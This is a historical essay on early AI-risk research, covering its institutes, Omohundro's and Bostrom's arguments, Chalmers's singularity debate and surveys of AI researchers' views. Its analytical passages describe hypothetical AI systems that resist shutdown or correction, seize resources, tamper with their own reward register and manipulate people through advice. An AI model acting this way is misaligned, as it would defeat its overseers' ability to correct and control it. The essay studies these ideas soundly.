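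## The small groups that worked on the question, 2000–2014

When the AAAI panel met in 2009, a few people outside mainstream AI already had jobs that included studying how people might lose control of intelligent machines. They worked at small institutes, argued with one another online and presented papers at a new AGI conference series. They are the best counterexample to the claim that the question was orphaned before 2015.

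### The institutes and their size

Yudkowsky co-founded the oldest of these institutes, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI), in 2000. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, its original mission was to build safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. Yudkowsky thought the first superhuman machine able to rewrite itself might gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and he hoped to make it friendly before that happened. The institute later stopped trying to speed up advanced AI and concentrated on the dangers.

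Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats from advanced AI and other large questions about humanity's prospects. In 2012 Jaan Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Rees was a surprising founder, because in *Our Final Century* he had placed Vinge and Kurzweil on or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Horvitz made the same comparison in 2009. Rees's support for the centre is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind about AI, since the centre also studied other dangers, such as engineered viruses.

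Very few people did this work. In a draft chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) described the researchers, grantmakers and donors who dealt with existential risks of every kind as a "presently tiny" group. A few years later the Singularity Institute produced an introduction to its subject, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It had six authors: Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon of the institute, three visiting fellows, and one person with no stated affiliation. An author list doesn't show how many people the institute employed, but MIRI's own estimate that fewer than five people were working full time on alignment in mid-2014 also suggests a small staff.

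These people also did not see it as their job to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. In a version of the same introduction, MIRI denied "having the job of foretelling that it will go well or poorly". It wanted to find ways to make a good outcome more likely. That is a reasonable aim for a charity, but it meant that someone looking for an expert judgment of the size of the danger would not get one from MIRI.

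### Omohundro's chess robot

The first AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008. At a workshop afterwards, Ron Arkin spoke about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines instead. Stephen Omohundro then had ten minutes to explain why even a chess robot could be dangerous. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of what he said, argued roughly as follows:

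1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however somebody built the system.
2. A chess robot plays no more chess once people switch it off or give it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both.
3. It could play more and better chess with more energy, matter and computers, so it has a reason to take them, and no particular reason to care whom this hurts.
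4. A better version of the robot would play better for the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to improve itself and to work around any barrier that prevents this.

The last three steps apply equally to a machine that makes shoes. Omohundro concluded that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would have these tendencies, which he called drives. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, says in its abstract that the drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". So he left open the possibility of a safe chess robot, but thought a harmless goal was not enough to make one.

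Omohundro supported the first step with a theorem from economics. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could drive in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel. The theorem implies that anyone who avoids every loss of this kind must act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro expected that a machine able to examine and rewrite itself would remove such flaws, as long as this did not take too many resources. One objection is that people are intelligent and do not obviously maximise anything. He could reply that people can't rewrite their brains. But the theorem does not determine what the machine would value, and it might value letting its owner correct it.

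Omohundro also discussed a robot whose goal is to increase the number in the register where it counts its wins. This robot doesn't need to play chess, because it can just change the number. McCarthy's machine with the reward button had found a similar shortcut in 1972. Omohundro thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. This is harder than it sounds, because a machine learns about the world only through its own sensors and records.

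Omohundro had expected audiences to agree that this was a problem and start designing safe systems. Instead, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), people at some of his lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, objects more calmly that an optimising algorithm has no use or meaning outside the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search. A chess program, for example, searches through chess moves, and pulling out a plug is not one of them.

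This objection answers the argument, and it is correct about the chess programs of 2008. But Omohundro was describing a robot that can predict the effects of its actions in the world, including letting somebody unplug it, so the objection is reassuring only if nobody builds such machines.

### Yudkowsky's chapter of 2008

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) is a 38-page chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited. In the 2006 draft, he explained that he cited no major works on the subject because, as far as he could tell, there were none.

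Yudkowsky's main claim was that people think they understand AI when they don't. We predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place, which works because people are so alike, but fails with anything that isn't human. Old science fiction magazines, for example, showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumes that an insect would find women attractive. Yudkowsky thought that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, so nobody could infer from a machine's intelligence whether it would be kind or cruel.

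Yudkowsky gave the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to a related mistake, assuming that a machine will do something because it can. A superintelligent machine could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it may have no reason to, so it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them. He applied the point to pessimists as well as optimists, since a machine's ability to wipe out humanity or cure diseases does not show that it would do either.

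Yudkowsky argued that people can predict where a capable system will end up if they know what it is aiming for. A visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but knows they will arrive at the airport. He therefore thought researchers needed to build a machine with a particular aim and have good grounds for expecting that aim to benefit people. He feared they would instead keep adding algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the combined system, and merely assume it would be friendly. McCarthy had warned Michie about much the same route to AI in a letter that Yudkowsky had probably never seen.

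Many people told Yudkowsky that friendly AI was impossible because a machine could always rewrite its own rules. He answered that being able to do something is not a reason to do it. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he didn't want people to die. A machine might still change itself by mistake. Yudkowsky noted that engineers use formal proofs to check chips with 155 million transistors, and suggested that a machine might check its own changes the same way. He did not work the idea out, and a proof would only help if somebody had first stated the right aim.

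Bill Hibbard and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had both commented on the draft, disagreed with Yudkowsky in public. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that machines could learn to value human happiness by learning to recognise it in faces and voices. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, and used it as an example of technical failure, in which a system doesn't work the way its designer thinks. Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning merely separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, as Yudkowsky himself did. Hibbard was right about the terminology, but a machine with the wrong motive is dangerous whichever algorithm it uses.

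Goertzel's complaint was more damaging. He accepted that AGI might be an existential risk, but the institute held that building it without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had not found a clear logical argument for that claim, so he had to construct one himself in order to criticise it. If the institute had not set out its central argument clearly enough for a sympathetic colleague to find it, AI researchers with other work to do can hardly be blamed for not answering it.

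### Bostrom's papers before *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence since the late 1990s. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. Like Minsky's machine, it takes over the Earth, which it turns into a paperclip factory. Limiting the order to a million paperclips may not help, because the machine can never be completely certain it counted correctly and might use the whole planet to keep checking.

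In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom separated two claims that such examples combine. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. His instrumental convergence thesis, which develops Omohundro's drives, holds that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists some of these steps, including increasing intelligence, improving technology and acquiring resources. If both theses are true, we can't rely on a cleverer machine to be kinder, and it may harm people while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them. Together they establish a danger but not its size, because they don't cover how often designers would get the goal wrong.

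Some people denied the orthogonality thesis. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, so highly capable machines would tend towards it. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute: followers of Kant think that reason can correct a person's values, while followers of Hume think it only helps people get what they already want. Awret (2012) writes in *Introduction* that most AI researchers lean towards Hume, which would mean they can't rely on Waser's reassurance.

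Around the end of 2014, Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues restated the worry about the off switch as a problem about utility functions. If a machine's utility function scores shutdown lower than continuing, the machine will resist being switched off. If it scores shutdown higher, the machine will try to make people press the button. If the designers adjust the scores so that the machine is indifferent, it may take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent. Turing, Wiener and Good had all discussed switching machines off, but this version gave other researchers a definite problem to solve.

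### Chalmers and his critics

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, was the most prominent academic to examine the intelligence explosion in these years. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to write *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He remarked that one would expect the subject to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers greatly, but "in practice, this has not been the case". Most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books, and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He listed the exceptions he knew of in a footnote: Bostrom, Hans Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson, the Oxford institute, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000.

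Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which premise was false. Leaving aside disasters and decisions to stop, he argued that:

1. People will build human-level AI within centuries, if only by copying the workings of the brain.
2. Within decades of that, somebody will extend the method to build AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Within further decades, such machines will lead to superintelligence, as far above us as we are above mice.

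The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis: that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had simply assumed this in 1965. Chalmers offered some support for it, writing that the difference between Turing and an average person is fairly small, but Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it compares two people at one time and doesn't show that each generation of machines could improve on itself as easily as the last did.

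Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

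The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak in New York and complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers "reads too much science fiction". More considered replies came after Chalmers and Uziel Awret decided, at a conference in Tucson in 2010, to invite commentaries. They received enough to fill two special issues. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) counts 26. About four thought a singularity likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven wholeheartedly so. Of the eight contributors Chalmers classed as AI researchers, only Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott were sceptics. These counts don't show what the field thought, because the editors invited many of the contributors, and people who think a subject silly tend to decline. They show even less about opinion on catastrophe, since someone like Kurzweil could expect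 a singularity and look forward to it.

The replies are more useful for testing whether the argument had a known flaw. Chalmers judged that three of the seven committed sceptics engaged with it in detail: McDermott, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. He was judging his own critics, but he explained his judgements. For example, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that intelligence requires understanding, not just information processing. Chalmers replied that the argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout.

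Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that machines of one class can never create machines of a more powerful class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room in it for machines more intelligent than Einstein. Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to copy soon, and Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries for it.

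McDermott's reply, *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), deserves the most attention because he was an established AI researcher who addressed Chalmers's reasoning. He pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers said he had defined each step to be at least a certain size, so McDermott would have to show that the steps would shrink. McDermott also doubted that any method of building AI could be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his second premise needs only a small extension, and that more intelligent machines would then find new methods.

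McDermott made a stronger version of this point in a separate note, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), arguing that no extendible methods exist "unless P = NP". If P = NP, computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubted. Muehlhauser and Salamon answered that an intelligence explosion needs no such method, only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. Muehlhauser said that McDermott agreed after reading this. He also said that, because of a misunderstanding, the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's main reply, so its readers did not see the objection at its best.

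Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought his case might largely depend. Aleksander came close, if Awret was right to read him as saying that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised the doubt more neatly. If we could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at everything, including training teachers, that teacher could train a better one still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, so an argument of this form needs some further reason to think the gains will continue. The philosopher David Thorstad later developed this objection into a full critique in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which argues that Chalmers and Bostrom never adequately supported their assumptions about growth.

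McDermott thought it was a bad idea to spend much time on the singularity, given the threat of environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. A hundred people would have been more than twenty times the number MIRI estimated were working full time on alignment in 2014.

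### A book, a journal issue and a survey

More academics took up the question over the next few years. *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 book that reprinted the AAAI panel's interim report, included short replies to many chapters by other writers. James Moor, who had defined computer ethics in 1985, co-edited it. Omohundro contributed a chapter that returned to the chess robot and, according to the abstract on his site, considered how limits on computing power would affect his argument. Bringsjord and two colleagues argued in the same book that belief in the singularity was a matter of faith.

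In 2014 the philosopher Vincent Müller, who also polled AI researchers with Bostrom, edited an issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* on the risks of AGI. Omohundro wrote there that military and economic competition was pushing people to build systems that act too fast for human supervision, a concern Wiener had raised in 1960. The issue also included Miles Brundage's paper on the limits of machine ethics. AI researchers might read this journal for their own work, unlike the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

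*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, grouped the proposed remedies into measures for society to take, such as regulating research; external constraints, such as confining a machine; and designs that would make a machine safe from within. Chalmers and those who replied to him had already argued over such remedies. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine that would prevent anyone from building a more powerful one until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary machine of equal intelligence, so somebody would probably have a more intelligent machine by the time it was ready. Hanson suggested binding machines with legal contracts, as older generations bind younger ones. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer in return, or that the machines would have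 much reason to respect human law. The survey laid out such disputes for newcomers, but it appeared in a physics journal, *Physica Scripta*, where few AI researchers would have come across it.

### Whether they owned the question

By 2014 these groups had gone a long way towards owning the question. A few people had jobs that included answering it, and they criticised one another in public. MIRI itself published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's view that a single self-improving machine could quickly overtake everybody else. Later work also built on earlier work. Bostrom built on Omohundro, and Chalmers referred readers to a book-length Singularity Institute document for a deeper treatment of machines' values. Professional credit was the weakest part of this ownership, because a philosopher at Oxford could make a reputation from the research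 but it did little for a career in AI.

So some people did have the job of studying AI catastrophe before 2015, and the argument about deference must rest on the narrower claim that no established field studied it. A sceptic can accept this and still give the groups little weight because their members were self-selected. Few people who thought the Singularity Institute's purpose absurd would have joined it. Many of the ideas also came from the extropians mailing list, and Muehlhauser traces important parts of the later public writing of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel to discussions there. Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in the debate, was a research associate at Bostrom's institute. Because these people had talked to one another for fifteen years, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

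AI researchers were self-selected too, since few people would spend their lives building something they expected to end in disaster. The better reason to be cautious about the institutes is that most of their staff had never built the kind of system they worried about. Yudkowsky was self-taught and Bostrom was a philosopher. They could show that a goal-directed machine would have reasons to resist its owners, but they had no special knowledge of whether engineers would build such machines or how well engineers could train them to behave. Most people with that knowledge worked elsewhere, and few of them had read the arguments.

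## What AI researchers answered when polled and interviewed

Most AI researchers had no part in these groups. If they had still considered the danger privately and reached a settled view, they should have given similar answers when asked. But Michie's 1972 respondents disagreed about the risk of a takeover, and pollsters took little interest in the field's future for the next three decades.

In 2006 the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the 1956 workshop. The organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 said never and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Someone who held either view had little reason to wonder whether such machines would be safe.

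### A poll at an AGI conference

In March 2009, a month after the AAAI panel met, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington. They described the results in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research, though six were still doctoral students and one was a patent attorney. They were asked to estimate the chance that the first machine able to pass for a person in conversation would turn out badly for humanity. They were asked this three times, supposing that the machine came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company.

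The answers "diverged wildly". Four people put the chance above 60% no matter who built the machine. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, so most thought the danger depended partly on who built it. Some worried about the machine itself and others about the people who would control it, and the figures therefore combine loss of control with ordinary misuse.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that people who attend AGI conferences are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive. The respondents' median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), concluded that people should take the prospect of human-level AI in the near term seriously. Even this small and like-minded group disagreed about whether it would be dangerous.

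### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger poll between November 2012 and May 2013. They wrote to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" or "singularity", terms that might have put some people off. This meant a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average probabilities, with the two good outcomes added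 together.

| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

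The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who come closest to representing mainstream AI research, were much less worried than the others. Together they put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 7% on average, which is still far from dismissing it.

The figures are average probabilities, so they don't show how many people were worried. The 29 most-cited authors would average about 8% whether they all wrote 8%, or 27 of them wrote 2% and two alarmed dissenters wrote 90%.

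The most-cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. They put the chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions at 5% within two years after reaching that level, and 50% within thirty years. So most of them doubted a sudden intelligence explosion but thought superintelligence was possible.

### Who replied, and what the question assumed

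Seventy-one of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply to the original invitation. If they had all put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the average for all 100 would have been 2.3%. Some refused because they thought the subject foolish. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided".

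Most of the people polled had not replied, so Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to answer and got three more replies. The two from the most-cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group did on average. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that sceptics about timing had been less likely to reply, but they admitted that three replies were too few to settle it. They compared only the dates, so this check cannot show whether people who thought the machines harmless had been less likely to reply.

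The choice of whom to invite also mattered. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so their members knew who was asking. The invitation to the most-cited authors mentioned that Bostrom would use the answers in a forthcoming book with "Dangers" in its subtitle. This may have attracted people who shared his concern, or critics who wanted their views counted.

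Some respondents objected to the questions. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, which collects their remarks, Tom Ziemke found it odd to force "non-believers" to assume that high-level machines would exist. Their answers are easy to mistake for estimates of the overall danger. Someone who thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, and an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do, puts the overall danger at 4%. But the assumption is useful, because without it a low estimate could mean either that the respondent thinks the machines would be safe or that they think the machines are impossible.

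Another problem is that people disagreed about what counts as bad. David Davenport thought that superior machines would probably replace humanity and that this was "probably a good thing", an evolutionary step like the one from Neanderthals to modern humans. He could have marked humanity's end as a good outcome. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, complained that the questions treated the impact on humanity as a single thing, when people have very different ideas of good and bad.

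### The reasons behind the numbers

From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel, a contributor to Less Wrong, emailed researchers a standard list of questions about AI and extinction and published their replies, which included reasons as well as numbers. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) later collected the interviews. Kruel chose whom to ask, and many people declined or ignored him. Marvin Minsky, the first person he wrote to, never answered. The interviews therefore can't show how common any view was, but together with the comments on Müller and Bostrom's poll, they show what kinds of reasons researchers had.

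Several researchers were calm because they thought human-level AI was far away. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina, one of four researchers in Kruel's *Q&A with Experts on Risks from AI #2*, had long had such questions and was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher, thought concern was low because the technology was well behind earlier predictions. Michael Littman, who works on machine learning, gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2062 and put the risk of extinction at "epsilon", a mathematician's term for a tiny quantity. He complained to Kruel that people who saw his robots always asked whether they were the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and that the question stopped all useful discussion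 of the research. Five years later, Littman still thought human-level machines were very far off and did not think work on the long-term danger was valuable, according to jefftk's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). The distance of human-level AI is a good reason to work on something else first, but it doesn't show that people could control the machines when they arrived.

Others thought the machines impossible or the idea of them confused. Mark Bishop could imagine machines that outdid people in narrow jobs, but not one that combined these skills with general understanding, so he felt he had to answer "never" and "zero". He relied on arguments by Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle, which many AI researchers rejected. Peter Bentley of University College London called "human-level intelligence" a largely meaningless phrase and thought a pot plant more likely to take over the world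 than an AI. He expected intelligent computers to be very friendly, because people are "the ultimate in killers" and it would be stupid to get in our way. But a machine that could defeat people would not have this reason to be friendly. Bentley did see a danger from AI so stupid that it kills us by accident, which is close to Wiener's fear of a war machine that kills people without meaning them any harm.

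Thomas Dietterich, who had served on the AAAI panel, made the most developed case that the danger was manageable. He told Müller and Bostrom that he could imagine machines that drew conclusions from all the world's information to advise people, but had extremely limited permission to act. The main danger would then be that the machines manipulated people into acting for them. He doubted this would happen, because machines with different owners would have to work together. Pat Hayes, another AI researcher, described a similar superintelligent machine to Kruel, one that only answers questions, like an unworldly boffin with no ambitions. He thought the probability of extinction was zero.

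This is essentially the tool argument that Karnofsky never saw an AI researcher use, although at least two had used it in writing during the years when he was looking. The argument is serious because a machine that cannot act has far fewer ways to do harm, but it depends on people continuing to deny machines permission to act. Dietterich saw no obvious market for machines that act by themselves at a human pace, but companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It is also unclear why manipulation would need several machines. In Good's 1970 story, a single machine took power by advising its owners.

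Some researchers already considered the danger serious. Stuart Russell wrote that economic and military pressure would speed up progress, and that intelligence, because it is general, would be harder to manage than engineered organisms. He thought the field needed to take itself seriously, and added, "It is time to grow up." The roboticist Tijn van der Zant wanted to know which research would make AI likely to help people rather than wipe them out. Bill Hibbard was more afraid that AI would let a small group dominate everyone else.

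Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, is harder to classify. He told Kruel that the goals of Less Wrong were extremely important, and he wanted safety work to begin at once and grow as AGI came closer. He gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance of becoming superhuman within five years of reaching human level. Yet he put the probability of extinction from AI this century at 0.01%. A reader found these figures hard to reconcile. Nilsson did not explain them, but he may have assumed that machines could be superhuman at paid work without wanting or being able to take over, or that people would develop safeguards in time.

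Other people had no view to report. One anonymous respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey studied AI to help people improve their own intelligence, and had "no interest or opinion" about the questions. One of the experts who declined Kruel's interview said he ought to know more about the subject but didn't, and another said he was a roboticist rather than a futurist. Pollsters usually count such people as missing, but they matter here because they were competent and left the question to somebody else.

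### Whether the doubters knew the argument

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, discussed the danger at length with Muehlhauser in a dialogue that Muehlhauser published in 2012. Wang did not accept that an AGI would improve itself so quickly and so far that people would lose control of it. In his comment on Müller and Bostrom's poll, he said he expected AGI to differ from what most people imagined. He reasoned that an intelligent machine would have very different experiences from a person, so it would learn to solve different problems and would not necessarily match people in most professions. This is a good objection to treating intelligence as a single scale on which machines overtake people. But Good's argument only requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and Wang's objection does not rule that out.

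It is less clear what the other doubters knew. A reader of Kruel's second set of interviews remarked that only Nilsson, of the four researchers, seemed familiar with Omohundro's argument about the drives of AI systems. Nilsson had recommended one of Omohundro's articles. Bentley's and Hayes's replies support the reader's impression. Bentley dismissed machines that become "self aware" as in films, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require self-awareness. Hayes was reassured that a machine would have no emotional attitude to people, friendly or unfriendly, though Omohundro's chess robot has none either.

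Kruel did add a question about what the researchers had read, but it concerned mathematical theories of ideal AI rather than the argument for catastrophe. Plaisted answered that his research did not relate to those theories. Whether someone knew the theories does not show whether they had thought about the danger.

### The argument put to researchers in 2016

Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers about the argument itself in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published papers at major machine learning conferences, and 352 (about 21%) replied. Each person answered a random selection of the questions. In one question, the survey team presented Stuart Russell's version of the argument, that a highly capable machine with the wrong objective may bring about extreme results nobody wanted, and asked whether it pointed to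 an important problem.

The blog Slate Star Codex, whose author disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, reported the answers. Only 11% of respondents said the problem was not real, and another 19% said it was not important. The remaining 70% considered it at least moderately important, though just 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field. Asked about working on the problem now, 63% called this less valuable than work on other problems, and about 8% called it more valuable.

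The simplest explanation is that most of the researchers found the argument reasonable but thought it too early to act. McCarthy had reached a similar conclusion in 1972, and Selman recalled the AAAI panel in much the same way. That conclusion depends on forecasts, and these researchers' forecasts were unreliable. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. When the pollsters asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2139, although the two questions mean almost the same thing. The respondents also expected machines to take nearly fifty years to do original high-level research in mathematics, but AI systems were doing it within ten.

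The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The most-cited authors had given Müller and Bostrom an average of 8%, but a few alarmed people can pull an average upwards, so the two results don't show that researchers had become less worried. The 2016 answers also don't show what researchers would have said about Russell's argument before 2015, since *Superintelligence* and the open letter had made the subject much better known by 2016.

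Later surveys have been larger but have not produced agreement. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to authors from six leading conferences and journals, and about 15% replied. The 1,714 respondents included in an AI Impacts table gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, 13 years earlier than respondents had given in 2022. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

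### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field surveyed researchers on how well they knew the argument. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and received 111 replies. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's term for the thesis he built on Omohundro's drives. His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. So most of these researchers did not know the standard term for a central part of the argument ten years after the Puerto Rico conference.

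The people who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that fears of catastrophe were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.30, for agreement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

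That may be true, but the correlation doesn't show that the worried people are right. People who know the most astrological terms are also more likely to believe in astrology, because believers bother to learn them. Researchers may likewise read about the dangers of AI because they already fear them. The safety researchers in the sample also tended both to know the vocabulary and to be worried, so their answers would produce some correlation even if the two were unrelated among everyone else. A sceptic could also point out that the more concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

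People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the term for this. Seventy-seven percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and this opinion had almost no relation to whether they knew the term.

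Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of whether ignorance causes scepticism. He randomly assigned respondents to read an excerpt by Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. He asked for their opinions before and after. Those who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and reading a short passage is a weak substitute for studying the arguments, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

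## Public dismissals and public concern in 2014 and 2015

Pollsters and interviewers had questioned AI researchers by email, but in late 2014 journalists began asking the best-known ones about AI catastrophe for publication, after famous people outside the field had started to warn of it. The physicist Stephen Hawking published an article on superintelligent machines with Russell, Tegmark and another physicist in April 2014. In October, Musk said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and Bill Gates voiced concern on Reddit in January 2015. Most of the remarks that people now quote as the field's dismissal of the danger were replies to these celebrities or to headlines about them.

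### Malice and consciousness

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose previous company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, advised everyone to relax in an essay for his new company's website. Robohub republished it on 11 November as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, because a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people. A deep learning program could pick out the cats in videos, but it didn't know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. A Roomba doesn't know that people exist, and treats a person in its way like any other obstacle. Brooks did not expect faster computers to fill these gaps. He compared the problem to landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which people managed only after more than a century of flight, by working out the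 mathematics of stalling.

This is a good argument that human-level machines were not close. But a Roomba is harmless because it is weak. A far more capable machine that did not distinguish people from obstacles could be dangerous without hating anybody, which is roughly what Bostrom feared. Brooks was right that a machine would have to understand people well to outwit them, but this only delays the danger until somebody builds such a machine.

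He was also more confident of the delay than his evidence justified. He wrote that the work would most likely take centuries, then cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no difference between experts' predictions and other people's, and concluded that everybody was guessing. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes Sotala's reply that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction.

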